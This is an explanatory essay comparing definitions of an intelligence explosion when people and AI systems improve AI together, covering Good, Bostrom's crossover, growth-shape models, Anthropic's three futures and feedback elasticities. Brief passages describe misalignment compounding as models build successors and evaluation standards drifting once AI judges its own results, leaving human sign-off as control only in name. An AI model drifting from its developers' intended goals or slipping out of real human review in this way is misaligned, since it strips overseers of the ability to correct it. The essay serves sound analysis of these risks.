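# Whether an intelligence explosion still counts as one when humans and AI systems improve AI together

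## What the term means and where people enter the process

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. In the usual picture, an AI system becomes good enough at research to build a better AI system, which builds a better one still, until machines far surpass people. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. As of 2026, AI systems take part in AI research alongside people. Engineers and scientists use them to write code and run experiments, and the resulting models help with the next round. This is joint improvement, in which people and AI systems both contribute to each cycle. Whether a steep rise in intelligence produced this way would count as an intelligence explosion depends on what the term requires, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

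### Good's definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than itself. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, with human intelligence "left far behind". He added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

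Here Good explicitly defines only the ultraintelligent machine. He presents the explosion as a consequence of building one, which makes the machine a sufficient condition, but he does not say it is a necessary one. His argument therefore neither covers nor rules out a case in which people and weaker machines together raise intelligence just as fast.

People build the first ultraintelligent machine, but the definition leaves them little to contribute after that. A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at picking research problems and judging results. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. His proviso about docility gives people control over the machines, or at least the hope of it, but no part in the design work. In one line,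 Good credits the machine with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and man with imagination. That division of strengths could support a partnership only with machines short of ultraintelligence, since an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at imagining things too.

The passage also does not specify how quickly humans would be "left far behind". And Good compares his machine with the cleverest individual, whereas a modern AI laboratory is a large organisation, so a machine could outperform each of the laboratory's researchers individually and still achieve less than all of them together.

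Good (1951), in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one. He thought people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

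Good's fullest account of the human part is in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay from the year he gave the first of the talks behind his famous paper. In it, people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat", which suggests a smaller role rather than none. An endnote defines "explosive" only by speed, as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Good even allowed for an explosive development led by people. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope would lie with specially bred men and women, and the ceiling might last only until these geniuses attacked the problem. He thought it more likely that no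 ceiling existed. The essay concerns an explosion in science and the arts rather than in intelligence, so it cannot settle how to read the later paper, but Good's use of "explosive" in it did not exclude people.

### The process and its possible result

Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion are often conflated. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains in AI capability help to produce further gains, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, an entry from an online community that has long discussed the idea, treats the two as the same thing. It describes an agent that analyses the processes that produce its intelligence, improves on them and creates a successor that does the same, and it calls this loop the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers stays closer to Good in *The Singularity*, where every generation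 of machines builds a cleverer one and the explosion is the resulting rise in intelligence.

It helps to distinguish the feedback process from an explosion, because the process can run without producing one. Suppose a first round of AI-assisted research raises capability by 10 points, the help from those 10 points yields another 5, those 5 yield 2.5, and so on. Every round contributes to the next, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

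*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers research in which humans still do almost all the work and research in which AI does all of it. It also covers systems that edit their own files, systems that build entirely new systems, and gains that quickly fizzle out. By this definition, joint improvement by humans and AI is already recursive self-improvement, but whether it can lead to an explosion remains open.

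A third term, "takeoff", means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers describe it by its speed and shape. It usually ends in superintelligence, which Brundage (2015), reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. An intelligence explosion would make for a fast takeoff, though a slow takeoff could also lead to superintelligence. Joint improvement can begin well before takeoff, while the AI systems are still weaker than the researchers they help.

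### One cycle of AI research

People's role is easiest to see in a single cycle of AI improvement. For example, a laboratory might want its next model to learn as much as the last one from less computing power.

The first step is to choose a problem. A research lead may suspect that the training process spends too much effort on easy examples. An AI system might suggest the same thing after reading the records of earlier runs, and the lead could accept or overrule it. The next step is to design an experiment, which means deciding what change to try, how small a model to try it on, and what to compare it against. A person or an AI system can draft the design, and either can criticise the other's draft. Similarly, one can write the code and the other can review it. Running the experiment takes mostly computer time. A person or an AI system can launch the run and watch for faults, but neither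 can make the chips run faster.

Judging the result is harder, because the new method may save computing power only on the one test the laboratory used. An AI system can assemble the comparison and argue for an interpretation, and the laboratory can let either a person or the AI system decide whether to accept it. If the verdict is favorable, the laboratory trains the next model with the new method. Training takes a great deal of computing power, so a person may want to approve the run even where AI systems prepare the data and supervise it. The laboratory then starts the next cycle with help from this better model.

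"AI does most of the work" can refer to the hours spent, the number of steps completed or the contribution to the final gain. If choosing the problem takes an afternoon and writing the code takes three weeks, an AI system that does the coding while people do everything else may account for most of the hours but only one of the six steps. Neither figure measures its contribution to the final gain, because a badly chosen problem can waste the whole cycle.

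Researchers have already used AI at several of these points. Forethought lists cases where they used it to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, design a more efficient way to multiply matrices, help write code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve such systems step by step. It calls these minor examples of partial automation.

The loops also differ greatly in length. Forethought calls the time one trip around a loop takes its "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations and chain reactions. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's finest chips could take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, may take seconds. A person has time to act within a cycle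 that lasts months, but not within one that lasts a few seconds. Forethought expects the very short loops to stop producing gains quickly if everything else stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold around the same model is unlikely to get far. So the loops that AI could most easily run alone may be the ones that produce the least progress on their own.

### Four shapes of growth

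Some definitions of an intelligence explosion depend on how capability grows. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. In singular growth, capability reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model.

The table starts each shape at 100. Its super-exponential row uses a pattern of monthly rates from Forethought, extended by one month. The singular row adapts Forethought's example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers do the work that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next. Solomonoff's doublings take two years, then one year, then half a year, but the table uses months instead of years.

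| Shape | Rule | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 each month | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Exponential | add 10% each month | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Super-exponential | add 10%, then 20%, 30%, 40% | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 |
| Singular | doublings take 2 months, 1 month, ½ month and so on | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | infinite |

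The increases in the first three rows look fairly modest at this scale. After a year, the linear row would reach 220 and the exponential row 314. The super-exponential row would reach about 31,000 if its rate kept rising by ten points a month. That number is huge, but it is finite, and the row would remain finite at every later date. The singular row follows the curve 400/(4 − t), where t is the number of months, and the curve has no value at month four.

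Economists often write this as one equation. Let A be the capability of AI, and let it grow at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant and p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and singular, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time, when p is above 1. The equation has no term for who does the research. It also can't produce growth between exponential and singular, which Forethought argues is an artifact of the formula. If dA/dt = A log A, for instance, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

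The gap becomes much wider once the model treats research as a series of cycles. If every cycle takes some minimum time, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains become. Singular growth needs cycles that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Cycles of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a month and so on would all fit into one month, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on would not fit into any finite time. Forethought thinks it highly unlikely that real cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default form of very fast growth. A minimum length for training runs is enough to prevent singular growth, and so is a person who must read the results before the next cycle begins. A definition that required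 singular growth would therefore probably exclude fully automated research as well as joint improvement.

Forethought also sketches what it considers a plausible course of events. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the research cycle shortens towards machine speed and the percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once research is fully automated, the rate stops rising, and growth continues as a much faster exponential until it nears some limit and levels off. In this sketch, the growth rate rises while people are still handing over research to AI, so someone who looks for acceleration and someone who looks for full automation would give the explosion different dates.

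The shape of growth can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can likewise determine whether AI progress counts as super-exponential, although Forethought shows that singular growth stays singular under most changes of scale.

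Progress can become much faster without changing the shape of its curve. If AI help made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. That might well count as explosive by the standard in Good's 1962 endnote.

### The same words for different things

Current usage does not settle which of these features matters. In July 2026 two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published a note on recursive self-improvement after co-writing an economics paper on the subject. They found that everyone takes the term to involve feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, but that people disagree about whether it requires anything more. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Lambert keeps it for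 feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark for fully autonomous growth. Although the dispute is nominally about what to call the process, Lambert's usage adds a condition on the outcome, and Favaro and Clark's adds one on who does the work.

The researchers at METR chose not to use the term in a technical sense. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up through feedback even if outside inputs do not grow. This suits their purpose of forecasting capabilities, but it does not define an intelligence explosion. Existing answers to that question use four tests.

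The strictest definition of an intelligence explosion requires AI systems to carry out the whole cycle of improvement alone. A more lenient one lets people stay involved as long as AI systems do most of the work. Another requires growth to accelerate, however the work is divided. The loosest requires only some feedback between the capability of AI systems and their further improvement.

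## The view that AI must do the work alone, or most of it

The strictest condition in current use comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the AI company Anthropic. They reserve the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and they write that AI cannot yet do this. Under Forethought's broader definition, Anthropic's own laboratory would already qualify.

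A definition of recursive self-improvement that requires full autonomy is easy to extend to intelligence explosions. If an explosion is what recursive self-improvement produces when it runs fast enough, then under this definition people and AI systems working together cannot produce one, however fast AI capabilities rise.

As far as is publicly known, nothing has met this condition. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that the leading laboratories do not report systematically on how much they have automated, so the public record may be incomplete.

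### Anthropic's three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls. More data and computing power might not produce research judgment, or chips and electricity might run short. Existing systems would still spread through the economy and change a good deal. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same curve.

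In another scenario, the efficiency gains keep compounding. AI systems do a large part of AI development, while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points towards this scenario. They also expect the steps that have not sped up to hold back the rest, and say that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

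The last future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The pace then depends entirely on computing power or on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. People have a much smaller role, mostly overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

Compounding gains can be fast even when they fall short of full recursive self-improvement. If 100 people do the work of 10,000, each is a hundred times as productive. That figure is for organisations in general, and bottlenecks would reduce it, but if only a tenth of the gain carried over to AI research, the research would still go ten times as fast. Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, never acquires good research taste, their evidence still implies "compounding acceleration". So they expect joint improvement to feed on itself and speed up,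 but they don't call it full recursive self-improvement because people still choose the goals and decide which results to trust.

Such a narrow definition can mislead anyone who uses it to decide when to start worrying. METR (2026) made a related complaint about a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR thought the report's overall argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, which could also add to the danger. This objection applies to the risk argument and doesn't refute the definition, since a company could reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for full autonomy and watch for acceleration separately.

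### Why removing people might change the kind of process

Defenders of the strict test have to explain why handing the last human step to AI differs from handing over the earlier ones. Handing over the coding made research faster, and handing over the design of experiments may make it faster again. Handing over the choice of problems, which would make the research fully autonomous, could be another speedup of the same kind. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes it roughly this way in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He says the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

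*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, uses history to distinguish "weak recursion" from "strong recursion." In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. Metalworkers used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as the essayist knows, this has never happened. Even humans don't do it, since each generation inherits more knowledge but nobody designs better brains for their children.

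Iron tools helped people discover steel, but people have always had to work out for themselves what to try next. According to the essay, weak recursion could still raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than anything seen so far. Strong recursion would be new in history, but that does not make it the only possible cause of a very steep rise.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that doing the work autonomously is a separate achievement from doing parts of it well. He starts with systems that already improve themselves to some degree. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a fixed learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some changes make it better at finding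 further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman grants that such systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but he thinks they come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

He compares the problem to building a living cell from scratch. Chemists have made many of the components, but these also have to work together and keep one another going. Reactions that succeed in isolation can fail when other compounds are present. In one experiment he mentions, adding a compound sharply reduced the yield of lipids. Similarly, an AI system might write code, propose experiments and analyse data well while people quietly fix whatever goes wrong between these tasks.

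A made-up calculation shows how much such repairs could matter. Suppose that in 5% of its cycles, an AI laboratory makes a serious mistake that its AI systems can't detect, such as adopting a training method that only looks good because the test is faulty. Suppose also that one such mistake spoils everything built on it. The chance of completing 20 cycles without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a person catches nine of every ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.5% and the chance rises to about 90%. The person prevents a mistake in fewer than one cycle in 20, but without that help the laboratory's work would probably be spoiled within 20 cycles. A good record of joint improvement is therefore weak evidence that the AI systems could carry on alone.

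Klainerman doubts that AI systems could do the work alone, because he thinks the great advances in science come from new concepts, which optimising towards a given objective does not produce. Favaro and Clark give new concepts less weight. They write that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both views could be right. AI systems might improve themselves unaided for four years and then stall until a person devised a new design. The process would pass the strict test over those four years but fail it over the decade, because a person had supplied a necessary step. A claim of full autonomy therefore needs to specify a period.

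Removing people would also change what limits the pace. A laboratory can buy more chips, but it cannot quickly add experienced researchers. If AI systems did all the research, the laboratory could add researchers by buying chips or by finding algorithms that need less computing power. Research would then directly increase the supply of researchers. As long as a step still needs a person, part of that supply stays fixed, and how much this limits growth depends on how essential the step is.

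I think the best reason to treat full autonomy as different in kind, at least as strong as the historical one, is that it would change who decides what counts as better.

People who judge results hold every new model to a standard from outside the system, but when AI systems do the judging, the standard is itself a product of earlier rounds and can drift as the models change. Favaro and Clark worry about a version of this problem, in which the rare cases where today's models behave in ways their developers did not intend (misalignment) could compound as models build their successors.

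All this justifies a separate name for fully autonomous improvement, but it doesn't show that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence requires full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI facilitating its own research and development, and treats full autonomy as making an "explosive" transition more likely. A footnote explains that "self" is purely structural and means only that the process refers back to itself, so the word alone is not a reason to exclude human involvement.

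Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, goes further and counts human researchers as part of the system that improves itself. His model centres on "operational closure", the fraction of the possible research speedup from better AI that is achieved after the whole development process. Suppose better AI could in principle speed up research by 10%. A laboratory where people efficiently check and adopt the AI's ideas might achieve 8%, while a fully automated one whose results keep failing evaluation might achieve 2%. The laboratory that relies on people would then have the stronger feedback. Burtsev adds that closure can fall as the volume of work rises, for example when human reviewers can't keep up, so this advantage may not last.

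### A laboratory that needs one signature

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems choose the problems, run the experiments, interpret the results and plan the next model. A person's only role is to approve each training run. Read literally, the strict test excludes this laboratory no matter how fast its models improve, because every cycle includes a human act.

If AI must do all the work alone, a laboratory where a person has to sign off on each step is not undergoing an intelligence explosion. That conclusion is hard to defend if the person signs everything unread. A neighbouring laboratory with identical AI systems and no signature requirement would train the same models in the same order, only a few minutes earlier each time, so either both laboratories are undergoing an intelligence explosion or neither is.

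Suppose the person instead turns down one run in ten because the model might be dangerous. The laboratory loses some work and may have to change direction, so the person has authority over the research. But AI systems still produce every improvement that reaches the next model.

Now suppose the AI systems submit twenty plans for each run, and the person signs the one that looks most likely to produce a better model. Choosing well among them is research judgment, even if it is as quick as signing. Dog breeders shape a breed in much the same way, by choosing which animals mate. The laboratory could test whether the person contributes to progress by replacing their choice with a random draw for a while. If the models improved just as fast, the person's judgment was adding nothing to capability.

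It is unclear which of Anthropic's three futures this laboratory belongs to. People "judge results" in the future of compounding gains, and they oversee and verify in the future of full recursive self-improvement. Someone who reads a plan before signing it could be doing either. If the AI systems need one day to prepare and train a model and the person needs six days to read the plan, the laboratory spends six-sevenths of its time waiting for a human. It divides labour as in full recursive self-improvement, but its pace is set mainly by the human reader, not by computing power.

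Controlling AI research is also different from doing it. *Iron Makes Iron* calls for people to control AI development in fact and not only in name. A person who understands the plans and can stop a run has real control, even though the AI systems plan and carry out the development of their successors, which the essay calls strong recursion. Someone who signs approvals without reading them has control only in name, but a definition based only on whether a human is present would treat the two cases alike.

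Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more workable rule. They call recursive self-improvement autonomous when AI systems do much of the work of finding, testing and adopting successive improvements, with only limited direction from people. Such systems may still rely on equipment and supplies that people provide, they write, but "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified". For the laboratory above, this might mean specifying that AI systems do all the research, while one person approves each training run, taking a day over it and refusing about one in ten on safety grounds. That is far more informative than "autonomous" or "not autonomous", but the rule is a less definite test because "much" and "limited" are not quantified.

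Some dependence on people has to be acceptable, or nothing would qualify. Klainerman lets an autonomous AI system draw on outside computing resources, power and data, as a living thing draws materials and energy from its environment. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, sets a stricter standard in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He says a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. By that standard, relying on people in a chip factory would make an AI system less autonomous, even if it had designed its successor unaided. Few living things would meet an equivalent standard. Data is harder to classify, because books that people wrote long ago are plausibly a resource, but a person who rates a new model's answers is both supplying data and judging results.

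Several classifications use a scale rather than a single dividing line. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts systems partly by how much of the improvement loop they complete without people, and says Anthropic's essay describes a continuum, from people writing all the code to agents that train their successors. A preprint that Live Science describes has five levels, from development that people largely lead to AI that improves how it improves itself. These schemes are compatible with the strict test, since a scale can have a definite end. But the laboratory with one signature would be so close to that end that it seems arbitrary for the test to exclude it.

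### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

A more lenient test lets people stay as long as AI does most of the work. Its best-known source is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a certain effort raises a system's capability by 12 points a month, doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance raises it by 24 points a month. Effort enters the equation in the same way whatever its source.

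Bostrom defines the crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to the chapter, explains his reasoning that a smarter machine can improve itself more than a less smart one, so optimisation power rises with the machine's ability after the crossover. Bostrom presents the crossover as a landmark that a system may pass during takeoff. Using it to define an intelligence explosion is a further step, but a natural one, because it marks when the machine becomes the main cause of its own improvement.

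A simple version of the equation shows what happens at the crossover. Suppose that each month people supply 10 units of effort and the AI system supplies one unit for every 10 points of its capability, and that each unit raises capability by one point.

| Capability | Effort from people | Effort from AI | Monthly gain | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
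| 200 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 11% |

The crossover comes at 100 points, but growth doesn't jump there. The system gains 19 points a month when its capability is 90 and 21 when it is 110. The feedback has been running since the start, and at the crossover it becomes the larger part of the total. Growth in percentage terms actually falls, towards a steady 10% a month. So AI can go from a minor contributor to almost the only one without any super-exponential growth. If recalcitrance fell as capability rose, the figures could look quite different, but the falling recalcitrance would be part of the cause.

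A comparison in the reading guide gives the majority test more support. It models two projects that each start at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all of its own inputs, while the other initially gets most of them from outside. The self-supplying project reaches its "singularity" far sooner and more abruptly. The other doesn't reach the crossover until it is as large as the world that helps it. The source of a project's inputs can therefore greatly affect its later growth, even when two projects grow equally fast at first.

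The guide also restates the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast. But if Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them around, improving every product by 10% might make the employees almost 10% more productive. Google would then have reached the crossover as the guide defines it.

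In this example, Google's employees still do the work. The "system" that improves itself is the whole company, including its employees, and only people outside the company count as outsiders. On this reading, an AI laboratory could pass the crossover with all of its researchers still working, provided that its own models and tools had become its main inputs. If the system is only the AI model, those same researchers are outsiders and their work counts against the crossover. The majority test therefore can't be applied until someone defines the system. A commenter on the guide similarly asks for a quantitative sense of where the crossover is supposed to lie.

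### Who gets the credit for joint work

The table above adds the efforts of people and AI together. In real research, each often needs the other, because progress takes both good ideas about what to test and enough time to test them.

In an invented example, people working alone make progress at speed 1, and AI systems working alone manage only 0.1 because they pursue too many dead ends. Together they reach speed 3. Taking away the AI systems would lower the speed from 3 to 1, a loss of 2, so most of the progress depends on them. Taking away the people would lower it to 0.1, a loss of 2.9, so nearly all of the progress also depends on the people. The losses add up to 4.9, more than the total speed, so they can't both be shares of it.

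The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint product. It credits each contributor with what they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If people come first, they add 1 to the speed of research and the AI systems then add 2. If the AI systems come first, they add 0.1 and the people then add 2.9. People therefore get (1 + 2.9)/2 = 1.95, and AI gets (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05, which is 35% of the credit even though AI tripled the speed of research.

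Other rules give different answers. The last one in the table credits each side with its speed when working alone, then divides the extra 1.9 they achieve together in proportion to those speeds.

| Rule | Credit to people | Credit to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first, AI gets what it adds | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| AI first, people get what they add | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 1.95 | 1.05 | 35% |
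| Joint gain split by speed alone | 2.73 | 0.27 | 9% |

These rules therefore assign AI anything from 3% to 67% of the work in the same laboratory on the same day. The Shapley value is the most principled of them, but it is an odd test for an explosion. With two contributors, it splits the joint gain equally, so the larger share always goes to whichever side would be faster alone. Suppose people and AI together reached speed 100 while their speeds alone stayed at 1 and 0.1. People would get 50.45 and AI 49.55, so research a hundred times as fast as before would fail the majority test. If the AI systems then improved just enough to reach speed 1.1 alone, they would pass, even if the joint speed stayed at 100.

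A laboratory also has no easy way to learn these numbers. It could let its AI systems work without people for a month, but it would be unlikely to make its researchers work without AI for a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that a company could record, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. These would help to track change, but neither shows how much people and AI each contributed. Capital spending includes chips for experiments that people designed, so its share can rise when chips become more expensive. Researchers' hours are also a poor measure of contribution, since a quick decision can matter more than weeks of coding.

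A count of completed tasks leaves out the people who set them. *Iron Makes Iron* makes this point about a METR study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. The essayist suspects that human researchers did much of the work of specifying those tasks, guided by objectives from managers and executives, and so reads the study as evidence of weak recursion.

The speed of progress is also different from the change in that speed. Suppose that in the invented laboratory the same people worked the same hours before and after the AI systems arrived. The arrival of the AI systems then accounts for the whole increase in speed from 1 to 3, although the Shapley value credits people with 65% of the speed afterwards. Bostrom's crossover concerns what drives improvement, and by that measure people still contribute more than the AI does.

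## The view that the growth decides, whoever does the work

On another view, whether improvement counts as an intelligence explosion depends only on the pace of progress, not on who gets the credit. Joint improvement by humans and AI systems counts if the feedback between AI capability and AI research makes progress accelerate enough, however many people take part. Fully automated research doesn't count without that acceleration.

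Sienicki and Sienicki share part of this view. In their account, the loop of recursive improvement can include people, automated tests and computing infrastructure as well as AI agents. They add that greater AI participation does not by itself show that sustained recursive improvement has begun.

A test of growth classifies the laboratory that needs one signature and its neighbour that needs none the same way, as long as their models improve at nearly the same rate. The test also fits many of the reasons people worry about an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that sudden progress leaves less time to put safeguards in place, that institutions may lag behind, and that a small technical lead could open a large gap in power. These concerns apply whether or not a person chose the experiments. However, a test of growth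 would miss the risk that standards drift once AI systems judge their own results, because that risk depends on people's role.

### Shape and speed

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good's paper onwards, some of which concern the shape of growth. Davidson and three co-authors call growth explosive when it becomes super-exponential. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

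Other definitions concern speed. Ho and Whitfill describe a software intelligence explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into one through software advances alone. Economists have set similar thresholds for the whole economy. Nordhaus's is 20% growth a year and Davidson's is 30%, so an economy growing by 25% a year would meet only Nordhaus's.

Growth can pass the test of speed without passing the test of shape. Suppose AI capability has grown by 20% a year under human researchers. In one laboratory, AI help then makes research ten times as fast, and the pace stays there. Capability now multiplies by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, every year. That is a decade of progress in a year, which passes any reasonable test of speed. But the percentage rate is constant, so the growth is exponential and fails the test of shape.

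In another laboratory, the growth rate rises by one percentage point a year, from 20% to 21% to 22%. Its growth is super-exponential from the start, but in the twenty-first year the rate is only 40%. At that rate, the laboratory makes less progress in one year than it would have made in two years at the original 20%.

Human history has followed the same pattern as the second laboratory. Forethought cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population has been roughly proportional to its size. His model produces singular growth, but for most of that time a person would hardly have noticed any growth in a lifetime.

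Unless the first laboratory's speed-up arrives all at once, its percentage rate has to rise for a while on the way to ten times the old pace, and during that time the laboratory also passes the test of shape. A test of shape therefore needs a minimum duration for the acceleration, much as a test of speed needs a minimum speed.

Neither test shows why progress has sped up. The growth rate could rise because investors are spending more, and that kind of rise isn't self-reinforcing. To tell whether a rise is self-reinforcing, someone has to measure how much progress in AI speeds up further progress.

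### Measuring the feedback

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists built a model to study whether AI progress could reach self-sustaining acceleration, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train models). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, partly because its broadest meaning covers almost every technology in human history.

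The condition allows outside inputs as long as they stay constant. A company with 1,000 researchers could keep them all and still meet it, if progress kept accelerating without more staff or chips. Full automation might not be enough to meet it, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improve.

The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Hardly any real process could qualify, for the reasons Forethought gives about cycle times. Self-sustaining acceleration, with some speed requirement, is a more useful condition for anyone who wants growth to decide the matter.

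The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory finds a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Researchers produce these improvements, and past improvements can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The paper expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

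Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. If the flow of new improvements also rises by 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate, which is exponential growth. Growth accelerates if the flow rises by more than 1% and slows if it rises by less. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the flow has risen by well below 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, so steady progress has taken more and more research.

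AI adds what the paper calls the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. If 1% more efficiency made models 2% more capable on some scale, and 1% more capability raised the flow of improvements by 0.4%, the core loop would have a strength of 0.8. If past improvements also raised the flow directly by 0.3%, the total would be 1.1, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

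To put real data into the model, the economists combine human labour, AI labour and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition is then that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first is the returns to research, often written r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. The paper sets r at 1 because it estimates that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and its estimate implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each additional point increases research effort, which the paper puts very roughly at 9%.

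On these figures, if a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, its next models score 4.5 points higher. At 9% a point, those models raise its research effort by about 48%. But when r is 1, the next doubling needs twice the original effort to arrive as quickly as the last one. The next doubling will therefore take longer unless the laboratory increases its effort by a further 35% from outside the loop, by hiring people or buying chips.

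Each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for better models to supply all the extra effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

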